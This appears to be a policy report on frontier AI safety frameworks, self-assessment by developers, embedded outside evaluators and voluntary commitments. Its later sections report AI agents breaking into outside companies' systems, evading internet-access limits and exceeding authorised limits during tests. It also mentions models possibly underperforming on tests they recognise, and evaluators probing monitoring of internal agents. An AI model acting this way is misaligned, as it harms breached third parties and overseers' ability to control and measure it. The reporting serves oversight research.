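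Casper and colleagues also objected that five of the seventeen academics had not disclosed for-profit ties. One was a vice-president at Meta and the others had co-founded technology companies. In October 2024 the academics added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but it did not name the affiliations. These ties are a reason for caution about the academics' demand for strong evidence before any "highly committal" law. They matter less to the proposal to add demonstrated harms to a list of conditions, because that would make the companies accountable for more.

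Demanding a high standard of evidence can weaken the case for harm triggers, even though people have already documented discrimination by AI and nobody has documented an AI-assisted pandemic. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, a senior adviser at a Stanford centre on technology and geopolitics, who said there had been no "massive evidence" of AI discrimination.

They add that some biases are harder to detect than others. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to insult a demographic group, but it may still describe members of that group in subtly different ways. A trigger tied to a test of open prejudice would miss this discrimination. They therefore want governments to start with rules that produce evidence, then decide which restrictions it justifies.

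All seventeen academics wrote about the subject again in July 2025, with three new co-authors and a statement of outside interests. They now acknowledged that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries had used uncertainty to delay regulation. They recommended that governments encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more to the public, monitor harm after release, and protect outside researchers from legal action. Their most useful observation for harm triggers was that nobody had settled who must report an AI incident, what counts as one, or who should receive the report. They suggested learning from American rules on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure.

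They also distinguished harms that were already occurring (scams, sexual images made without consent, child sexual abuse material, unreliable output, bias and privacy violations) from those with only partial evidence at the time (including large-scale job losses, biological attacks and loss of control). On this account, several of the blueprint's conditions already held in 2025, and governments lacked only an agreed response. The group noted that fiscal, climate and disaster policy use if-then rules, but it left matching evidence to action for later.

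### What companies and the EU have done

In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks tracked in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Persuasion is also missing from the five "research categories" that the company studies as possible additions, which include nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Two months earlier, Raman and colleagues had quoted the company's own finding that its o3-mini model wrote arguments roughly as persuasive as human-written ones.

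Fortune (2025) reported that several people welcomed the clearer categories in OpenAI's new Preparedness Framework, while others criticised the removal of persuasion. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that this was the big change he was "definitely not okay with", because persuasion had been one of the strengths of the first version. OpenAI's approach has something in common with that of the safety engineers, who think harm depends on how people use a model and favour monitoring accounts. But in removing persuasion, OpenAI also dropped its promise to hold back a model that was too persuasive.

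Later in 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced tests for harms much closer to what the Raine family alleges, with one set for unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT and another for mental health. OpenAI compared the August version of ChatGPT's default model with an October update, using AI models to judge whether each answer broke the company's policies. These tests could supply the score for a harm trigger. But emotional dependence is not a tracked category in the framework, so a bad score does not activate its safeguards.

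In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the EU. It described the older framework as still the foundation of its approach. The new document covers harmful manipulation as well as cybersecurity, loss of control and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A risk much like persuasion had thus returned after thirteen months, in a document written to comply with the law. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework in August, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during testing.

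The EU's Code of Practice probably contributed more to the return of manipulation than California's law, which covers only catastrophic risks. The Code's safety chapter, from July 2025, requires every signatory to assess the same four risks, which do not include discrimination. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination, but the developer is the first to judge whether its model poses one. A company could write a discrimination threshold to comply with the Code, as Cohere and NVIDIA might for the risks they already list, but the Code does not require every signatory to have one.

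Two months after the Code appeared, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework. Under version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings and the change is likely to cause additional harm "at severe scale". The company calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

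Google DeepMind's researchers test for manipulation with experiments on people (Google DeepMind, 2026). They measure participants' attitudes, then randomly assign the participants to a comparison group without AI or to one of two groups with it. In one of the AI groups, the researchers explicitly steer the model towards manipulation. They then measure attitudes again and observe what participants do. The results cover both how well the model manipulates people and how readily it tries. This comes closer to measuring harm than a biology quiz does, but it is still a controlled test, and the threshold applies only to models that can do damage on a very large scale.

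Version 3.1 also added a lower tier for "significant" harm that falls short of severe. Google DeepMind applies this tier to weapons and to models that might undermine human control, but not to manipulation. A chatbot that persuaded a few hundred people to make ruinous decisions would therefore probably stay below every threshold. The company says its other safety policies address risks outside the framework.

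Under Google DeepMind's framework, evidence of past misuse can mean that a model needs stronger safeguards, and reports of incidents after release may lead the company to revise a safety case. But this applies only to incidents in areas the framework already covers, and the word "may" leaves the decision to the company.

Google DeepMind defines one threshold by an outcome. A model crosses it if the company "has used" the model to speed up AI development and progress has substantially accelerated from historical rates. Anthropic's threshold for automated research similarly refers to a doubling in the pace of progress. So neither company can easily object that a threshold must describe only what a model is able to do. However, both can observe the pace of their own research, whereas employers, lenders and the people they turn away hold most of the evidence about discrimination.

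## Whether developers can judge their own models

Under the leading frameworks, the developer decides whether its own model has crossed a threshold. Self-assessment involves four decisions: where the threshold lies, which tests to use as proxies for it, what the results mean, and whether the safeguards are good enough. A company could give any one of these decisions to an outsider and keep the others.

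### Who makes each decision

OpenAI sets its own capability thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, and its staff compile the test results in a Capabilities Report. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, assesses which level the model has reached and recommends what to do next. The group also reviews a report on the safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) quotes the rule that company leadership makes all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks". Leadership can also decide without the group.

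A committee of OpenAI's board can reverse a decision. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the directors must consider only the company's mission when they decide on safety and security, a concession OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. That gives them grounds to block a profitable release, but the directors rely on reports from the people they oversee. OpenAI requires independent security audits for models at its High level. It brings in outsiders to test other safeguards only if it thinks that this is necessary and that good testers are available.

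At Anthropic, the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) note in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that by April 2026 Anthropic's policy no longer named the tests that would show a model had crossed a weapons threshold. The company now settles this in each system card, the document it publishes about a model's abilities and risks. Google DeepMind's 2025 policy rewrite made it harder to tell who decides by replacing three named councils with an "appropriate governance function".

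Starr would have let the public decide where the threshold lies. The other three decisions are more technical but still leave a company a lot of discretion. As Kasirzadeh complained, nothing in Anthropic's first policy held the developer responsible for rating a model too low.

### How Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7 shows where a developer relies on judgement. The company's safety policy had two weapons thresholds. As a precaution, Anthropic had treated its models as past the lower one since May 2025. To cross the upper one, a model had to significantly help threat actors, such as a moderately funded team with expert members, make weapons far more destructive than Covid-19.

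Anthropic acknowledged in the card that Opus 4.7 and "many models already" gave such actors significant help if the wording was taken "at face value". It called this a very literal reading that "does not map on to the safety risks that our RSP focuses on". It said it would probably revise the wording and concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold. It wrote that even for the lower threshold, it was hard to be confident whether a model passed.

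Anthropic may well have been right about the danger. A threshold that many existing models already cross does little to identify an exceptionally dangerous one. Judges also depart from the literal text of a law when it gives an absurd result, but they did not write the law and do not sell the product in question. Anthropic wrote the threshold, decided that it did not mean what it appeared to mean, and avoided stricter obligations as a result. It deserves credit for explaining this in public, since outsiders could not otherwise have known that its decision departed from the wording.

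Outsiders can check some of the tests behind such decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic both use a set of questions about solving problems in virology experiments, which SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, helped create. The best models score about 52 per cent on it, compared with about 22 per cent for human experts. But outsiders cannot repeat Anthropic's own trials, which come closer to the real danger because they measure how much a model improves people's plans for the whole process. Plans improved 1.82-fold with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97-fold with Opus 4.5, just under a twofold mark that Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5.

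Anterola and colleagues warn that these trials were small and that Anthropic reported no confidence intervals. The difference between 1.97 and 2 could easily be chance. Recent models are also better at recognising tests, so Opus 4.6 may have performed below its ability. With evidence this weak, a company has to rely on judgement, and readers of the card have only the company's description of that judgement.

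### What ratings of the frameworks measure

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0 per cent on a criterion it did not mention, 25 per cent for addressing it partially, and 100 per cent for meeting the highest possible standard. One researcher first scored three of the four groups of criteria, and another scored the fourth, on governance. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency.

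Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33. Cohere scored lowest with 8, and the median was 18. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. The table lists the criteria that bear most directly on self-assessment.

| Decision | Criterion | Best score among the twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Where the threshold lies | Seeking outside guidance on how much risk to accept | 10% |
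| Which tests stand in for it | Having outsiders review the test protocols | No more than 25% |
| What the results mean | Having outsiders repeat the capability tests | 50% |
| Whether safeguards suffice | Having outsiders verify the safeguards against misuse | 25% |
| All four | Letting outsiders report findings without interference | 0% |

These scores support the critics' claim that companies promise very little outside scrutiny. The overall percentages are harder to interpret. A low score does not by itself mean that a framework is dangerous, because Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from an earlier SaferAI proposal and deliberately set them above current practice. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, which is a small conflict of interest of the kind that critics see in the developers. They scored Anthropic on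 its May 2025 policy, which the company has since rewritten.

A more important limitation is that the ratings cover what companies wrote, not what they did. A company could score well by defining its thresholds clearly, even if it set them too high to catch anything or broke its promises. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a system card. Another company might score poorly because it has not published its strict internal procedures. Stelling and colleagues say that nobody can tell these cases apart without independent audits.

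Companies' rankings depend on what is measured. Meta beat Google DeepMind by 21 per cent to 20 in the SaferAI study because it made more explicit commitments. AI Lab Watch, which looked at safety practices more broadly, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also covers more than frameworks. It ranked Anthropic first overall but OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because OpenAI worked with a range of outside testers. In broader ratings like these, a company can get credit for the tests it publishes, but the raters cannot establish whether it interpreted the results fairly because they do not have the underlying data.

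### What experts say about letting companies decide

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), published by Oxford's AI governance initiative, Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 experts to respond to 98 statements. Of these, 166 took part in September and October 2024. About 70 per cent of the invitations went to members of an expert network run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, and the rest to AI researchers outside it. The study also included a public consultation.

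Participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify and governments could enforce. They also agreed that conflicts of interest can influence the process, and that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, in ways that keep their models below a threshold. Most thought a company should disclose when a model crosses a threshold, but they disagreed about what else it should do.

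Developers could underestimate risks without anyone lying, because people whose employer wants to release a model may sincerely find the reassuring interpretation of an ambiguous trial more convincing. But the survey records what experts expect, so it is not evidence that companies have underestimated risks. To show that, someone would have to give the same raw results to the developer and to an independent group, and compare their conclusions across many models. Schuett and colleagues also acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds were desirable, and some participants doubted that thresholds were an appropriate tool at all.

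### Thresholds that every company would share

Giving all developers the same minimum thresholds and tests could reduce each developer's discretion. Anterola and colleagues tried to work these out in July 2026 for cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated research.

For cyberattacks, they use a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. A model would need extra safeguards once it could complete the whole attack at least some of the time using no more than 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). No model before 2026 had managed this. Of the models released in April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

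OpenAI put GPT-5.5 at its High level and added safeguards. Anthropic had no cyber threshold, so Mythos Preview's stronger result triggered nothing under its policy. Anterola and colleagues present this as a case for a common minimum. Anthropic still held Mythos Preview back from the public, so the lack of a threshold did not make it careless, but outsiders had no rule to check the decision against.

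The proposed rule has a statistical flaw. To keep one lucky attempt from deciding the outcome, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. With the type of interval they chose, a single success always puts it above zero, so the requirement changes nothing. Missing a dangerous model is a bigger concern. A model that succeeds on 5 per cent of attempts has about a 60 per cent chance of failing all of 10 attempts, but only about an 8 per cent chance of failing all of 50. Anterola and colleagues rightly say that testers must fix the number of attempts in advance, so whoever picks the number has a good deal of influence over the result.

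They also estimate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to the damage from cybercrime. They chose many of the inputs themselves and call the figure illustrative. The proposed minimum does not depend on it. The estimate is mainly useful for showing what a company would have to prove about its safeguards. To keep the added damage below $1 billion a year, restrictions on access would have to cut the exposure to about 1.5 per cent of what public access would create. Verifying this would require data on how often people get past identity checks, monitoring and refusals, and the company holds most of that data.

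Anterola and colleagues could not set a minimum for biological weapons. They found no test that was hard enough for current models, was accepted across companies and covered the whole path from planning to release. There are also almost no past attacks to compare an estimate with. Having an independent assessor judge Opus 4.7 instead of Anthropic would therefore have removed the conflict of interest, but the assessor would have faced much the same uncertainty.

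For automated research, they propose a threshold of AI progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months. At five times the trend, three months would bring fifteen months of normal progress. That is a year of extra progress, the same amount that Anthropic's doubled pace would add over a full year. They would measure progress by benchmark scores, so outsiders could check it without relying on a company's account of its own research. But outsiders could not say that anyone had crossed the threshold until the rapid progress had lasted three months, and they would not see the scores of models that a company kept to itself.

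### What developers can say in their defence

Developers have the unreleased models, the training records and the staff who know how to get the best performance out of a system. An outside team with a few weeks and limited access could easily underestimate a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure. OpenAI paused access and built new tests based on what it had learned. Outsiders could not have noticed these failures because they did not have the model. But OpenAI's existing pre-deployment tests had missed them too, which is a reason to doubt any decision that rests mainly on such tests.

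Developers also use outside testers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) argues that outside testers help validate safety claims and protect against blind spots. METR's *Updates* lists pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In 2026, METR staff also spent three weeks at each company attacking the systems that monitor its internal AI agents. At OpenAI, they worked with someone from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

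Developers' best evidence that they can judge their own models is that some have declared a model to be over a threshold, which a company that always found its models safe would not do. In September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. It had earlier treated GPT-5 as High for biological risk, while saying that it lacked definitive evidence. In November, Anthropic reported that it had met its threshold for automated research.

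These cases refute the claim that a developer will never rule against itself. They show much less about how often a developer misses a crossing or persuades itself that none occurred, because outsiders hear about the declarations and rarely see the evidence in borderline cases. A company also gives up less by declaring a crossing when it can still sell the model. OpenAI began releasing Astra within days, with restrictions on its cyber abilities. A declaration may also serve as marketing, as the cynics about Mythos Preview suspected.

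A developer's declaration is more informative to outsiders if an independent group has already reached a similar view, as METR had before Anthropic's filing on automated research. This is some reassurance that Anthropic was applying the threshold in a way that some people outside the company would accept, though it does not prove that METR's review influenced Anthropic.

### Testers from governments and nonprofits

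The British government's AI Security Institute ran the network attack test on Mythos Preview. It first reported 3 successes in 10 attempts and later 6 in 10, so even independent measurements of one model can differ a good deal. Taxpayers fund the institute, so companies do not pay their own examiner. But according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the company's agreements with the institute and its American counterpart are voluntary. After the institute reports what a model did in a test, the company still decides whether to release the model.

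METR is in a similar position, though it is not part of a government. It accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to METR's *Featured Research*, but companies give it free access to models. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it needs the developers' permission but not their money. A company that disliked one review could refuse to cooperate with the next.

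METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the closest thing to an outside check on how a developer reads its own evidence. For the first review, METR (2025) received an unredacted report and an internal critique by an Anthropic team, and interviewed key employees. For the review of the February 2026 report, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and showed METR five passages it had removed from the public version, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR tries to mark which of its conclusions rely on evidence that the public cannot see. The reviews can correct the record and influence later decisions, but they appear months after the reports, too late to stop a release that has already happened. METR first published its review of the February report in May, and its reviews of the August report in October and November.

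### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access Anthropic's employees have, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Anthropic has done more to keep its promise. In October it gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They still do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both companies wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish.

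On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four groups for a first phase of assessments. The table compares some of the two companies' terms.

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Its own findings, with no veto; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The weapons chapter of the August risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
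| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against the company, and whether it would notice | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of tests for misaligned behaviour | Nothing about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

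METR is the fourth group at OpenAI, where it will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest training run of one kind. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of groups in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. Apollo's team will stay for four months and Transluce's for six weeks. They cannot read the company's internal messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. OpenAI acknowledges that METR proposed a broader assessment. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, so the gap that Stelling and colleagues identified between a framework and compliance with it remains.

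The publication rules also differ. METR can say publicly that it considers one of Anthropic's redactions unjustified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. Apollo can explain how OpenAI's redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers would know that something was missing but not what it was.

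Employees also have to feel free to talk to outside evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had violated its policies on handling sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious about what they tell an evaluator.

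Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is accurate about access but not about authority. Banks cannot choose or dismiss their examiners, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose theirs and can let an agreement expire unless a law requires an audit.

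Payment is a further problem when the evaluator is a business. Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Accenture's AI subsidiary, Faculty, is leading the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the company they assess. Choosing a business partner is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own conditions for outside evaluators, which include financial and operational independence.

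Evaluators cannot all refuse payment from developers, because few organisations can raise $71 million from donors. Companies in many industries pay their own auditors. If every developer paid into a common fund, and a public body used it to pay evaluators it appointed, developers would fund evaluations without choosing who did them. No such fund exists for frontier AI.

Even the best of these arrangements affects only some of the four decisions. METR can question Anthropic's tests and how Anthropic interprets the results, and it can publish its own view of the safeguards, but it cannot change a threshold or hold back a model. Such a review is still much better than a system card that nobody outside the company can check, especially if METR says before a release that the company is wrong.

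The evaluators have so far concentrated on misaligned models, automated research and weapons, which are the companies' own priorities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a wider scope that includes fraud, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. Auditors could test a model for some of these, but much of the evidence of harm to users is in their conversations with it. METR is not allowed to see those conversations at Anthropic because they are customer data.

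## Whether voluntary commitments hold

A company that makes an if-then commitment can interpret the condition so that nothing triggers it, rewrite the condition or the safeguards, or drop the commitment. The people the commitment is supposed to protect can't refuse a change or sue over a breach, as the other party to a contract could.

Anthropic's rules make its policy easy to change. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice. The officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". Anthropic could make the policy harder to change, for example by giving the trust a veto or delaying every change for ninety days.

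### Smaller changes before 2026

Anthropic had been adjusting its promises since 2024. The table shows four changes from the policy's changelog.

| Version | Earlier promise | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Repeat the full tests after three months of improvements to a model | Repeat them after six | The short cycle left too little time to improve the tests |
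| 2.0, October 2024 | Stricter safeguards for a model able to copy itself and adapt | More testing and faster preparation instead | Ability at that level did not call for the stricter safeguards |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Define the tests for the next safety level by the time models reach the current one | Reconsider all thresholds whenever safeguards are upgraded | Capabilities do not arrive in neat levels |
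| 2.2, May 2025 | Protect model weights against all but the most sophisticated insiders working for a state | Exclude all sophisticated insiders and all those working for a state | The main weapons threat comes from large numbers of users, not a few employees |

Each reason is plausible on its own, but some of the changes matched the policy to what the company was already doing. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and the new version doubled the interval between tests. It also disclosed that its tests in one area had not been designed to provide the safety margin the policy required, and the new version dropped the fixed margin. The change on insiders took effect the same month Anthropic first activated the stricter safeguards. The company judged that its lapses posed minimal risk, and nobody would have known about them if it had not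 reported them.

Other revisions made the policy stricter. Anthropic added a threshold for automated research in 2024 and another for weapons in 2025, and in April 2026 it gave the trust the power to demand outside reviews.

A company can also depart from a threshold's literal wording and then rewrite it. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.7 had not crossed the upper weapons threshold, although it admitted that the literal wording suggested otherwise. In May it revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to this threshold and to the one for automated research. A careful company should fix a bad definition, but a company trying to avoid its obligations would do the same and give the same explanation. Outsiders could more easily tell the two apart if an independent body had to approve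 each new wording.

### What Anthropic dropped in February 2026

Anthropic's original policy, as PC Gamer quotes it, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outpaces the safety procedures. In May 2025, Anthropic still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

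Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations include the demand for a strong argument that catastrophe will not follow, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the company as "basically giving up on hard commitments".

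Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what every developer does, so if one pauses and the others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

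The argument depends on Anthropic being more careful than its rivals, and any developer can believe that about itself. If three companies all believe it, each has a reason to continue and none stops. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before competition had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind.

Its second reason is feasibility. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by defining the future safeguards leniently enough to meet them easily, but that this would have gone against the policy's spirit. It deserves credit for rejecting that option, but under an if-then commitment, a developer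 that cannot yet build the safeguards is supposed to wait. Such a promise demands little while the safeguards are easy to build, and Anthropic dropped it at about the point where it might have started to restrict what the company could do.

In April, version 3.1 made clear that Anthropic could still pause whenever it saw fit. Any company can do that, but the old promise was valuable because it committed Anthropic to pausing even if it wanted to continue.

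The firm commitments that remain mostly concern procedure. Anthropic promises to commission an outside review of its compliance roughly once a year, to let staff report breaches anonymously, and not to use contracts to stop employees from raising safety concerns. The reviewers check whether the company followed its procedures but don't assess whether its decisions were right.

For its own safety work, Anthropic now relies on a published roadmap of goals that it calls "not hard commitments". One goal was to build an internal method that was at least as good at finding ways around its weapons safeguards as the hundreds of outsiders who search for them in return for rewards. Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it achieved this on October 6, 2026, almost three months early. A goal can evidently still prompt work without a penalty for missing it, though Anthropic both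 chose this goal and judged the result.

### Promises that depend on competitors

METR's original proposal let a developer continue if its rivals posed unacceptable risks. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has similarly allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company must first confirm that the risk has changed and say publicly that it is making the adjustment.

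Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy made the exception the main rule. An appendix sets out when the company will delay for safety. The appendix applies to "highly capable" models, which in that version meant models able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
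- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their safety or delay until it can.
- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all about to build such a model, and one rival has strong safeguards while the other has weak ones. The first clause does not apply because Anthropic is not clearly ahead, and the second does not apply because one rival has weak safeguards. Anthropic therefore has no duty to delay in the close race that people worry about most.

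The clauses also favour continuing when there is doubt. They require clear or strong evidence about other companies' unreleased models. Anthropic will often lack this evidence, and according to the appendix it will then use its best judgement. Under Karnofsky's rule for his hardest tests, by contrast, a developer that could not show its model was harmless had to act as if it were dangerous.

One advantage of a conditional promise is that a company is more likely to keep it. If every leading developer adopted the second clause and could check on the others, each could delay without fear of being overtaken. That checking does not yet exist, but evaluators who work inside several companies might eventually provide it, if their agreements let them compare what they see.

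The appendix became more important in November, when Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated research. According to Zinner, the company said in the stock-market filing that it was still "evaluating the implications". Any duty to delay would depend largely on what Anthropic knew about OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which outsiders cannot check.

### How companies kept an earlier set of promises

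Frontier safety frameworks are too new, and companies disclose too little about them, for anyone to count broken promises reliably. The voluntary commitments that sixteen companies made to the White House between July 2023 and July 2024 offer a partial test. The companies promised, among other things, to test models before release, protect model weights, label AI-generated content and study societal risks, including bias and discrimination.

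*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into a rubric and scored sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was only a little over 50 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero.

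A zero in the last result means only that outsiders had no evidence of compliance. A company can guard its weights well without describing how, and it has some reason to keep quiet. But the lack of evidence is still a serious weakness in a public promise, because a company loses little by breaking its word if nobody can tell whether it kept it. The White House commitments were also vaguer than most frameworks, so they are an imperfect guide to how companies will treat a specific threshold.

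The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which draws on experts nominated by more than 30 countries, notes that most risk management is still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of it into law.

### The restraint that companies showed in 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic held back training or releases in 2026. The table lists the main cases and what appears to have prompted each.

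| When | Company | What it held back | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early August | OpenAI | Internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet stronger controls | Capability threshold |
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run until August 28 | Incident |
| August | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments, for several weeks | Probably incidents |
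| September | OpenAI | Training and much other use of its most capable models | Incident |
| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Test of the model's behaviour |
| November | Anthropic | Training of its next model, and general release of new frontier models | A higher safety standard, according to the company |

The first case is the clearest example of an if-then commitment working. Reuters reported on August 7 that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework. The framework requires safeguards during development at that level, and the company stopped the work that lacked them.

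OpenAI's other August pause came after its AI agents broke into another company's systems during a July test. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how long OpenAI kept the largest run on hold. In September, OpenAI stopped more work after an agent in training got round limits on its internet access. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), linked the pause to earlier incidents instead, but on either account something had already gone wrong. Anthropic announced its August pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), about a month after disclosing that its models had entered outside organisations' systems during badly configured tests.

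Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. Misaligned behaviour is not one of the three risk areas in OpenAI's framework, so OpenAI seems to have held the model back even though no capability threshold required it to.

Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up.

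As a result of these steps, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The number of issues suggests that much security work remained when Anthropic was training its earlier models, though Amodei thinks the rest of the industry is in a similar position.

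The timing makes it hard to rule out outside pressure. METR reported on November 5 that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who responded by promising a report on where the company stood against its policy and new steps on safety. Five days later Anthropic declared the threshold met, and Amodei announced the delay on November 30. His denial covers incidents, so the threshold or METR's findings could still have influenced the decision.

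These cases count against the claim that companies will never slow down unless a law makes them. They also weaken the case for capability thresholds, because only one of the six pauses clearly followed from a threshold. Anthropic's longest delay came nine months after it dropped its promise to pause. Incidents prompted at least as much restraint as capability tests did, which gives some support to triggers based on observed events. But those incidents were security failures, and none of the six pauses responded to discrimination or to harm to a chatbot's users.

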